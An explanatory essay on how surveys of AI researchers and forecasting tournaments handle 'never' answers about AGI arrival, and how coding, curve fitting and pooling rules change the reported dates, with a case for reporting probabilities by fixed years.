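Anyone surveying AI researchers must decide whether respondents can answer "never" and, if they can, how to treat that answer when calculating an average. Both decisions can change the result more than any disagreement among the researchers. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, one average changes by more than four centuries depending on how we count "never". In 2023, about three people who typed "never" were enough to raise another average above 700,000 years.

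### Early polls with a few boxes to tick

In 2006, researchers at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking the anniversary of the 1956 workshop, voted on when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 votes, 50 (41%) were for "never" and another 50 were for "more than 50 years". The organisers did not publish the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who published them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

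The participants also voted that day on when people would understand the brain well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. "Never" got 21% when the question was about the brain's basic operations and 14% when it was about its architecture. It got 41% when the question was about a machine that simulates "every other aspect" of human intelligence, which is a demanding milestone. The three milestones differ, but they are similar enough to show how much the wording matters.

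In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when we would achieve superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 193 Fellows, 80 replied, choosing from four answers. Nobody chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) considers the question too ambiguous and the answers too coarse to support many conclusions.

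Part of the ambiguity is that each Fellow could tick only one box. The share of people who tick "never" is different from the probability any one person gives to "never". Suppose each of 100 researchers gives "never" a 25% chance. If asked for a best guess, all of them might name a date, and "never" would get 0% of the votes. If instead 25 of them are certain the milestone will never arrive and 75 are certain it will, "never" gets 25% of the votes. The average probability of "never" is 25% in both cases. If all 100 give "never" a 60% chance, it could get every vote.

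So Etzioni's 25% doesn't mean that leading researchers thought there was a one in four chance that superintelligence would never arrive. The drop from 41% in 2006 to 25% in 2016 isn't good evidence of a change in opinion either, because the two polls used different milestones, respondents and answer options.

### A menu of years up to 5000

Müller and Bostrom collected more detailed answers in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For each probability, respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". As in many such surveys, respondents had to assume no major disruption to science.

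The 170 respondents came from four groups: 72 from two conferences on AGI and its risks, 43 from a conference on the philosophy of AI, 29 from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and 26 from the Greek AI association. The AGI conferences had the highest response rate, at 65%, and the Greek association the lowest, at 10%.

A "never" box for each of three probabilities shows much more than a single box would. Someone with a 20% no-arrival probability never reaches 90%, so they should tick "never" for 90% and still name years for 10% and 50%. The three counts therefore tell us roughly how no-arrival probabilities varied across the respondents:

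| Chance of arrival | Ticked "never" | No-arrival probability this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 people (1.2%) | above 90% |
| 50% | 7 people (4.1%) | above 50% |
| 90% | 28 people (16.5%) | above 10% |

If everyone answered all three questions consistently, two people had a no-arrival probability above 90%, five were between 50% and 90%, 21 were between 10% and 50%, and the other 142 were at 10% or below. The average no-arrival probability is about 4% if everyone is at the bottom of their range and about 18% if everyone is at the top. The share of these experts reported as answering "never" could be 1%, 4% or 16%, depending on which of the three questions is cited.

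Some respondents probably answered inconsistently. In an earlier question about which research approaches would contribute most to this kind of AI, 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who believed that should also have ticked "never" when asked when this kind of AI would have a 10% chance of existing, but only two people did. Perhaps some of the 17.8% meant that no single method would be enough.

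Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians and means. The last column of this table puts them back in as the year 5000, assuming that all 170 people answered:

| Chance of arrival | Median year | Mean year | Mean with "never" as 5000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2071 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 2201 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 2647 |

Even without the "never" answers, a few very late years make the means later than the medians. Entering "never" as 5000 caps those answers at the menu's final year, so the new means depend on where the menu ends. If we entered "never" as the year 10,000, the 90% mean would be about 3470.

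We can include "never" in the median without inventing a year for it, because we only need to rank it after every year on the menu. This makes little difference for a 50% chance, where the median moves to between the 52nd and 53rd percentiles of the named years. It matters more for a 90% chance, where only 142 of the 170 answers named a year. The median then lies between the 85th and 86th answers, at about the 60th percentile of the named years.

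Finding that year exactly requires the individual answers. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put the raw data online, but the results page on their conference series' website, PT-AI, now only refers readers to the paper. We can still estimate the year by assuming that the waits people named were roughly lognormal, with the published median and mean. The 60th percentile would then be a little after 2100. The same curve implies a standard deviation of about 430 years, close to the published 396, so the assumption seems reasonable. According to the abstract, the median respondent saw a nine in ten chance by 2075. Counting the people who answered "never" would make that date about 25 years later.

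The survey may also have missed people who would have answered "never". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check for this, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer. Only three did, and their dates were not generally later than those of their groups. This is weak evidence, because someone who objects as strongly as Dreyfus is unlikely to answer after a reminder.

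Walsh repeated the question in early 2017 with 200 authors from AI conferences and 101 robotics experts, but with a much shorter list of choices: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". For a 90% chance, the published medians are 2109 for the AI experts and 2118 for the robotics experts, both later than the last year listed. Walsh calculated medians by interpolating between the two nearest dates, which here requires choosing a date for "after 2100", and the paper doesn't give one. The respondents' answers support only "after 2100" for these medians. The medians for a 50% chance, 2061 and 2065, don't have this problem because they fall between listed years.

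### Two framings and two milestones

The largest survey with published forecasts of this kind is AI Impacts' 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, 15% of those contacted. The questionnaire had no box for answering "never".

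Half of the respondents got a "fixed-probabilities" version, which asked how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half got a "fixed-years" version, which asked how likely the milestone was within three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. People who think AGI may never arrive can easily answer the fixed-years version. Someone with the invented forecast from earlier sections would answer 40% for ten years and 60% for twenty. In the fixed-probabilities version, the same person would have no number of years to give for 90%.

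The fixed-years version produced later dates. For AI that can do every task, the pooled forecast reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years version and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities version. Room for "never" as an answer probably isn't the main reason, because there was a similar gap for milestones that few people doubt will happen. For example, the median respondent to the fixed-years version gave a 50% chance that the job of a retail salesperson could be automated by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities version, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by then. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

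They also described the milestone in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's definition of the same term. "Full automation of labour" arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

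The pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, even though the two milestones sound almost the same, since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Both dates were earlier than in the 2022 survey, which gave 2060 and 2164. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, which also appeared in 2016 and 2022. They note that only the tasks question assumed no major disruption, and that respondents thought about several specific jobs before considering all occupations. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) gives the same dates and doesn't explain the gap either.

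The earlier date gets most of the attention. Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave at least one of the two forecasts. Six of those gave only the forecast for tasks, and one also gave the forecast for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, also leads with 2047, although it adds that other ways of asking produce substantially different results.

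### Fitted curves that always reach 100%

Three answers are not a full forecast, so Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Here the distribution describes the waiting time itself, whereas in the section on averages it describes an unknown yearly rate. Like any ordinary distribution of waiting times, a gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, so the fitting treats every respondent as certain that the milestone will arrive eventually.

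For the tasks milestone, the fixed-years version used 10, 20 and 40 years, so a person with the invented forecast would answer 40%, 60% and 73%. The gamma curve closest to those answers gives about a 93% chance of arrival within 100 years and 99% within 200, but the person believes the chances are 79% and 80%. The answers were compatible with a 20% chance of "never", but the curve replaced it with arrival in the second half of the century or in the next century.

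The curve matters even more if the milestone seems far away. In the fixed-years version, at least half of the respondents gave full automation of labour a 10% chance or less within 50 years. These respondents didn't say when it would become 50% likely, or whether it ever would, so any such date comes from the shape of the gamma curve.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three answers. Adamczewski found that the fitting method tends to match two answers well and ignore the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, leaving 10% for "later or never", but the fitted curve cut that 10% to 0.02%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

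Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three answers, and the pooled forecast barely changed. Neither analysis includes a probability that AGI never arrives, so this result doesn't show that ignoring "never" is harmless.

### Typing "never" into a box for numbers

Some people given the fixed-probabilities version typed "never" or "infinity" when asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100,000,000 years, and report that the exact value made no difference to their results.

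Coding "never" as a larger number of years might not change the fitted curve. Suppose someone answers 10 years for a 10% chance, 30 years for a 50% chance and "never" for a 90% chance, meaning that the chance will never reach 90%. A gamma curve can pass through the first two points and reach almost 100% within a few centuries. If "never" is coded as 100 million years, the curve is at 100% there instead of 90%, an error of only ten percentage points. The error would be the same at a billion years. Arrival is certain under this curve, despite the respondent's answer of "never" for a 90% chance.

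The value makes an enormous difference to a plain average of the answers. Adamczewski published the raw figures for the fixed-probabilities version, in years from 2023:

| Milestone and chance | Mean | Median | 15th to 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% | 41 | 5 | 2 to 20 |
| All tasks, 50% | 1,310 | 20 | 7 to 50 |
| All tasks, 90% | 457,000 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| All occupations, 10% | 508,000 | 40 | 10 to 100 |
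| All occupations, 50% | 784,000 | 70 | 20 to 200 |
| All occupations, 90% | 1,010,000 | 100 | 35 to 500 |

About 390 people answered the occupations question in this version. Each answer of 100 million years raises their mean by roughly 256,000 years, so two, three and four such answers would produce almost exactly the means in the last three rows. If Grace and colleagues had entered "never" as a billion years, those means would be about ten times as large, but the medians would not change.

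This also suggests that only about 1% of respondents typed "never" for a 90% chance of full automation. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5% ticked "never" for a 90% chance of an easier milestone. Ten years of AI progress and a different group of respondents may explain some of the drop, but the format probably explains a lot of it. People are probably more likely to see "never" as an acceptable answer when it has its own box than when they are given an empty field for a number of years. Some doubters in 2023 may have typed a very large number instead. At least 15% of respondents that year gave 500 years or more.

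### Three ways to combine forecasts

Suppose three people agree on when AGI will arrive if it ever does, and all use the lognormal wait from the invented forecast. Two of them are certain that it will arrive, and the third thinks there is a 60% chance that it never will.

To average probabilities, we take each date and average the three people's chances of arrival by then. The pooled no-arrival probability is the average of 0%, 0% and 60%, which is 20%, and the pooled curve is exactly the invented forecast. To average years, we take each probability and average the dates at which the three people reach it. To use medians, we take the middle person at each date. The waits below are in years:

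| Pooling rule | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance | Pooled no-arrival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 6.1 | 13.8 | 46 | 20% |
| Average the years | 8.0 | none | none | 60% |
| Take the median | 5.1 | 10 | 19.6 | 0% |

The third person never reaches a 50% chance, so their wait is infinite, and averaging the years gives an infinite result. The same would happen if they were one doubter among a thousand. Adamczewski similarly rejects averaging years because extremely large answers always dominate the result.

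The third person's doubt doesn't affect the median, and wouldn't even if they were 100% sure that AGI would never arrive. But if one of the other two also gave "never" a 60% chance, its median probability would jump from 0% to 60%, while its average would rise from 20% to 40%. Averaging probabilities seems the best of the three rules for "never", because each person's doubt counts in proportion to its size. The average can still mislead if a few people carelessly give extreme answers.

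A fourth rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives extreme answers more weight. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The rule multiplies the odds from *n* people and takes the *n*th root. Adamczewski gives the example of two people who put a probability at 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds corresponds to 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the probability from the geometric mean falls to 1.0%.

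This rule fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%. In the three-person example, two people put the no-arrival probability at exactly 0%, which makes the product of the odds zero whatever the third person answers. If another person were certain that AGI would never arrive, the result would be undefined. Many respondents in 2023 answered 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski couldn't use the rule directly. Replacing those answers with, say, 1% and 99% would make it work, but the result would depend heavily on the replacements chosen. For this survey, averaging probabilities gave roughly the same result as using the geometric rule after raising every answer below 10% to 10% and lowering every answer above 90% to 90%. Adamczewski calls these limits quite extreme, since the survey asked people for dates at 10% and 90%.

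### How the choices moved the 2023 dates

Adamczewski's reanalysis makes three changes that affect the pooled dates. It combines the answers on tasks and occupations with equal weight, uses the flexible curves, and takes the median across respondents, whereas Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities.

| Version | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
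| Occupations, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date for occupations is 2110 here and 2116 in the original paper because of small differences in method.

The average forecast for full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because it includes people who strongly doubt the milestone. For dates around 2100, one large group of respondents was close to 0% and another was close to 100%. Even for 2500, when most respondents' curves are near 100%, a sizeable minority's are far lower. The average can't reach 80% until some of those curves rise, and they rise only because every gamma curve must eventually approach 100%. If more than a fifth of respondents had curves that stayed at zero, the average would never reach 80%.

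The median is mostly unaffected by that minority, so its 80% date is much earlier than the average's. It is also unaffected by the smaller group who expect full automation very soon, so its 20% date is later. In every case that Adamczewski plotted, the median gave later dates than the average at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones. A median forecast therefore looks more confident, even though the respondents are no more certain.

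Using the median changes the dates a lot, but Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement and still considers averaging probabilities reasonable. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience. Taking the median probability at each date seems to give the same curve as taking the median date at each probability, so nobody has to choose between the two. Adamczewski suspects this is a theorem but hadn't found a proof.

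For an odd number of people with steadily rising curves, taking the median probability at each date gives the same result as taking the median date for each probability. The median probability at a date is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the people's curves have reached 50% by then, which is also exactly when the median of their 50% dates has passed. The same argument works for any other probability. With an even number of people, the two methods can differ because the median is the average of the two middle values. For two people, this means choosing between averaging probabilities and averaging years. Among hundreds of respondents, the two middle answers are usually so close that the difference hardly matters.

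Of the other changes, Adamczewski is highly confident in using flexible curves, which barely affects the result, and moderately confident in combining tasks and occupations, which affects it a lot. Adamczewski most strongly recommends showing how much respondents disagree, with "very high" confidence, and the suggested wording for reports gives that range next to the dates. In the combined forecast, the middle half of respondents gave a chance between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. Some of that spread arises because respondents received different questions, so it overstates how much they would disagree about a single question.

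AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 note on the survey's methods, mentions a fourth round in 2024, with results "coming soon". The 2023 round still appears to be the latest with published forecasts, and its dates are old for this subject. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters but still expected slower progress than occurred. This is only weak evidence about how many researchers would still answer "never" if the survey offered that option.

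## Reporting the probability of arrival by given years

A forecaster can report the probability that AGI will have arrived by each of a few dates, instead of reporting an average or a median. The probability left after the last date goes under "later or never". For the invented forecast, the probabilities are 20% within 5 years, 40% within 10, 66% within 25, 76% within 50, 79% within 100, and 21% later or never.

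Every entry counts all futures, including those without AGI, so readers have no hidden condition to undo.

### Why the row always exists

Every entry in the row exists because the cumulative curve has a value at any date we choose, whereas a high percentile doesn't exist if the curve levels off below it. The shape of the curve after the last date doesn't affect any of the entries.

The row is also easy to get from a simulation. We count the runs in which AGI has arrived by 2036 and divide by the total number of runs. The code can store "never" as infinity or as the year 9999, as long as those runs stay in the total. With 1,000 runs, an entry near 40% is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points, no matter how heavy the right tail is.

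Here are the rows for four forecasts from earlier sections, with their mean waits:

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | Later or never | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented forecast, 20% never | 20% | 40% | 66% | 76% | 79% | 21% | infinite |
| Lognormal wait, AGI certain | 19% | 38% | 67% | 84% | 94% | 6% | 31 years |
| Unknown rate since 1956, *a* = 1 | 7% | 13% | 26% | 42% | 59% | 41% | infinite |
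| Unknown rate since 1956, *a* = 1.1 | 7% | 14% | 29% | 45% | 62% | 38% | 700 years |

The two unknown-rate forecasts have very different means, but their corresponding entries never differ by more than four percentage points. The two lognormal forecasts nearly agree up to year 25 but are 15 points apart at year 100. The row shows how much these two forecasts really disagree, and at which dates.

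### Scoring each entry when its year comes

Each entry is a yes-or-no forecast that anyone can score when its year comes. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if AGI has arrived by that year and 0 if it hasn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. If AGI arrives in year 7, the invented forecast scores 0.04 for its 5-year entry and 0.36 for its 10-year entry.

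As a member of the LEAP panel, Todd put a 7% chance on AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by December 2027. Todd counts an AI solution from September 2026 as reaching this milestone, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median date for a similar milestone was about 2054. That was clearly too late, but we can't score it the same way, because a median of 2054 implies only that the probability for 2026 was below 50%.

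An early arrival settles the entries for all later years at once, but a fair scorer still waits until each entry's own year to score it. Otherwise, the record at any moment includes long-range forecasts that events have overtaken but omits those that will eventually prove too optimistic. This objection partly applies to Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI, since some of the forecasts had months left to run. It doesn't apply to the 7% forecast, which will have the same score in December 2027.

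The entries in one row are also far from independent, because a single arrival date determines the outcome of all of them. Doing well on five entries for AGI is closer to passing one test than five, so judging a forecaster properly requires rows for many different milestones.

No score can confirm that AGI will never arrive, even after a century without it, though its arrival would refute anyone who was certain it never would. Suppose one person is sure that AGI will never arrive and another is sure that it will arrive in exactly 101 years. Both give a 0% chance of arrival by every date up to year 100, so if AGI has not arrived by then, both have perfect scores.

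### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced a well-known set of AGI forecasts in this format. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers. The last column here is what remains after 2100:

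| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 25.2% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 15% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 13% |

Only about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered this question, and just five of the experts specialised in AI.

Having one named person decide whether AGI exists is simple, but it makes the forecast depend partly on that person. Bostrom might have a stricter standard than most people, or wait years before saying anything. He was born in 1973, so the 2100 entry probably also depends on who would judge in his place.

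Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, the tournament scored long-run questions with reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This gives them a reason to think carefully now, but it rewards agreement with their peers, who may all be wrong.

The forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their 1% for 2030 now looks much too low. Their figures are still useful for comparison with the LEAP survey of 2026. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050, while the LEAP superforecasters' answers imply about 40% by 2047. The chance by 2100 rose much less, from 75% to 80%. So superforecasters seem to expect AGI sooner than they did, but to be only slightly more confident that it will arrive this century. The experts' figures are slightly lower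 in 2026 than in 2022, at about 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. But this is poor evidence that experts have become more sceptical, because the two surveys had different respondents and definitions of AGI.

Putting the dates side by side can also help respondents notice inconsistent answers. In a follow-up survey after the tournament, respondents gave a probability for transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output in some year exceeding the highest earlier figure by more than 15%. They also gave a probability for growth of that size by 2100, in a question that didn't use the term "transformative AI". The second probability shouldn't be lower, because any such growth by 2070 also counts as growth by 2100. Yet the median superforecaster gave 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. The experts' medians were 16% and 10%, and the AI specialists' were 15% and 5%. The difference in wording may have made people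 think of AI progress in the first question and ordinary economic growth in the second. If both dates had been in one row, most respondents would probably have noticed that their probability was falling.

### Recent forecasts in this format

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, give probabilities for two dates and use an unusually testable definition of AGI. Their AGI score gives equal weight to ten human abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, which leaves a 20% chance that this happens later or never.

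Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Because the overall score is an average of ten abilities, a model that still scored zero there could reach at most 90%, so it could not score above 95%. Khoja and Hiscott think closing this gap needs a breakthrough, while ordinary research and engineering should be enough for the rest. Someone who doubts that the breakthrough will come by 2030 therefore has a clear reason to give a probability below 80%.

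Halstead's forecast for the Automated Coder has the same form. If development goes as fast as is technically feasible, the forecast gives a 60% probability of arrival by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

Fixed dates also make it easy to track how a forecaster's views change. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* almost doubles its author's probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%. The author calls these guesses unstable, so a change of a few points would mean little, but this change is large enough to take seriously.

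AI Futures Project changed its forecasts even faster. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

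Calendar years work better than waiting times for tracking how a forecast changes. Suppose five years pass without AGI, and the person with the invented forecast updates on nothing else. Their chance of AGI by the original year 10 falls from 40% to 25%. Their chance of AGI "within 5 years" rises from 20% to 25%, which looks like growing confidence, but that period now ends at the original year 10 instead of year 5.

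### Two dates instead of one median

Adamczewski recommends against reducing the AI Impacts survey to the year in which AGI becomes 50% likely, and suggests saying instead that experts consider full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. This summary is only a few words longer than a median and shows how wide the forecast is. Adamczewski adds that writers can round the years to 2050 and 2100 without losing anything of value.

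An even shorter version is that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This is weaker because it leaves out the probabilities, so readers could easily take 2048 as the earliest realistic date, even though the forecast gives a one in five chance of arrival before then.

The two-date wording works for the LEAP experts, who would consider AGI unlikely (20%) by 2039 but probable (80%) by 2100. It fails for the invented forecast, whose curve reaches 20% after 5.1 years but then approaches 80% and never reaches it, so there is no second date to report. Using 79% instead would give a date 94 years away, which would mislead readers because most of the probability of arrival comes much earlier.

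The solution is to choose the later date first, then report the probability that AGI arrives by then. In 2026 the forecaster could say that AGI is unlikely (20%) by 2031 and probable (76%) by 2076, with a 24% chance that it arrives later or never. The same wording works for any forecast, except that "probable" has to change if the second figure is low.

Surveys that ask about fixed years already provide these probabilities, so nobody has to fit a curve to report them. For AI that can do every task, the median answers in the 2023 survey were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. By contrast, Adamczewski points out that no respondent directly answered a question about 2048 or 2103. Fitted curves are still necessary to combine questions that used different years, or to compare surveys from different years.

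### Using the row to make decisions

Many plans depend on whether AGI arrives before a particular date, and the row gives that probability directly. Under the invented forecast, someone starting a five-year PhD has an 80% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, while someone founding a research field that needs 25 years to mature has a 34% chance of seeing it mature before AGI arrives.

In an essay for Forethought, Ord warns against treating a wide forecast as a reason to pick a convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also find that outcome credible. Ord argues that governments should put more effort into planning for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. Ord also thinks that people who already work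 on AI risk may have focused too much on early arrival and neglected slower projects.

Some decisions need a single number that covers all dates. Economists discount later benefits and harms, usually by a fixed rate *r* a year. If AGI brings a benefit worth 1 on the day it arrives, and the wait is *T* years, the benefit is worth e^(−*rT*) today. If AGI never arrives, *T* is infinite and the value is zero. The expected value today is

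E[e^(−*rT*)] = *r* ∫₀^∞ e^(−*rt*) F(*t*) d*t*.

To see why, we can replace the single benefit with an equally valuable stream that pays *r* a year forever, starting on the day AGI arrives. The probability that the stream has started by time *t* is F(*t*). We get the formula by multiplying each year's payment by that probability, discounting it and adding up the results.

Discounted at 3% a year, a benefit worth a million pounds on arrival is worth £545,000 now under the invented forecast, a factor of 0.545. The similar forecast in which AGI is certain to arrive gives 0.584. These values are close even though the mean wait is infinite in the first forecast and 31 years in the second. The row alone gives a good estimate: joining its entries with straight lines yields 0.54 for the invented forecast. Dates after year 100 have little effect because they carry only 5% of the total weight.

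Discounting also avoids the misleading improvement in the earlier two-date example, where the conditional median fell from 60 years to 10 as AGI became less likely. The original forecast gave 35% to arrival in 10 years, 45% to arrival in 60 and 20% to "never". At 3% its discounted value is

0.35 × e^(−0.3) + 0.45 × e^(−1.8) = 0.334.

When 20 points move from "60 years" to "never", the value falls to 0.301, as it should when a benefit becomes less likely. If AGI is harmful instead, the same fall means the expected harm is smaller.

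The size of the change depends on the discount rate. At 1% a year the value falls from 0.564 to 0.454, while at 10% it falls only from 0.130 to 0.129. As the rate approaches zero, the value approaches the probability that AGI ever arrives, which is 80% before the change and 60% after it. People with the same forecast can therefore disagree about how much "never" matters if they use different discount rates.

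The formula also assumes that the benefit or harm is equally large whenever AGI arrives. Ord's point about preparation suggests that harms could be greater if it arrives early, in which case a planner would need a separate estimate for each period. The formula leaves out the money wasted on preparing for AGI if it never arrives.

### Which years to list, and when to add a single date

The choice of years affects what readers notice. A newspaper that prints only the first two entries of the invented forecast will draw attention to the 40% chance of AGI within ten years, while one that prints only the last two will show a forecast that hardly changes between year 50 and year 100. Both selections are accurate, so forecasters who publish regularly should choose a set of years and keep it, even when a different set would make a better story.

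When the reported years are far apart, most of the probability can also fall between two of them, which hides its timing. The tournament's superforecasters placed 54 percentage points between 2050 and 2100, more than in all the other periods together. Their median falls in that period, and linear interpolation puts it at about 2077, but the reported figures also fit a median in the 2050s or the 2090s. An entry for 2070 would have narrowed this range considerably.

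Survey respondents may also give different forecasts depending on whether the question supplies the years or the probabilities. In the AI Impacts survey, supplying the years produced much later dates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found no significant difference between the two formats when it asked AI researchers and the public when AI would have subjective experience. Given fixed years, the median researcher put the chance at 1% for 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Respondents given fixed probabilities couldn't answer "never", which may have made their dates earlier and less reliable, according to the study. The lack of a significant difference is encouraging, but it concerns a different milestone from AGI, so anyone reporting survey figures for AGI should still say which format the question used.

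Some readers will want a single date. Adamczewski expects a single headline figure to spread furthest whatever else a survey publishes, and gives this as a reason to combine the questions about tasks and occupations. It is also a reason to give a date here, because readers who don't get one may work one out badly. The unconditional median is the best choice, as long as it appears next to the row of probabilities and the forecaster says that it includes the chance that AGI never arrives. If the chance of arrival never reaches 50%, the forecaster should say that there is no median.

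With the replacement of remote workers as the milestone, a full report of the invented forecast fits into one long sentence:

> As of December 2026, I give AI that can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs a 20% chance of arriving within 5 years, 40% within 10, 66% within 25, 76% within 50 and 79% within 100. The remaining 21% is a 1% chance that it arrives later and a 20% chance that it never does. My median arrival year, counting "never" as a possible outcome, is 2040. These figures allow for bans and catastrophes.
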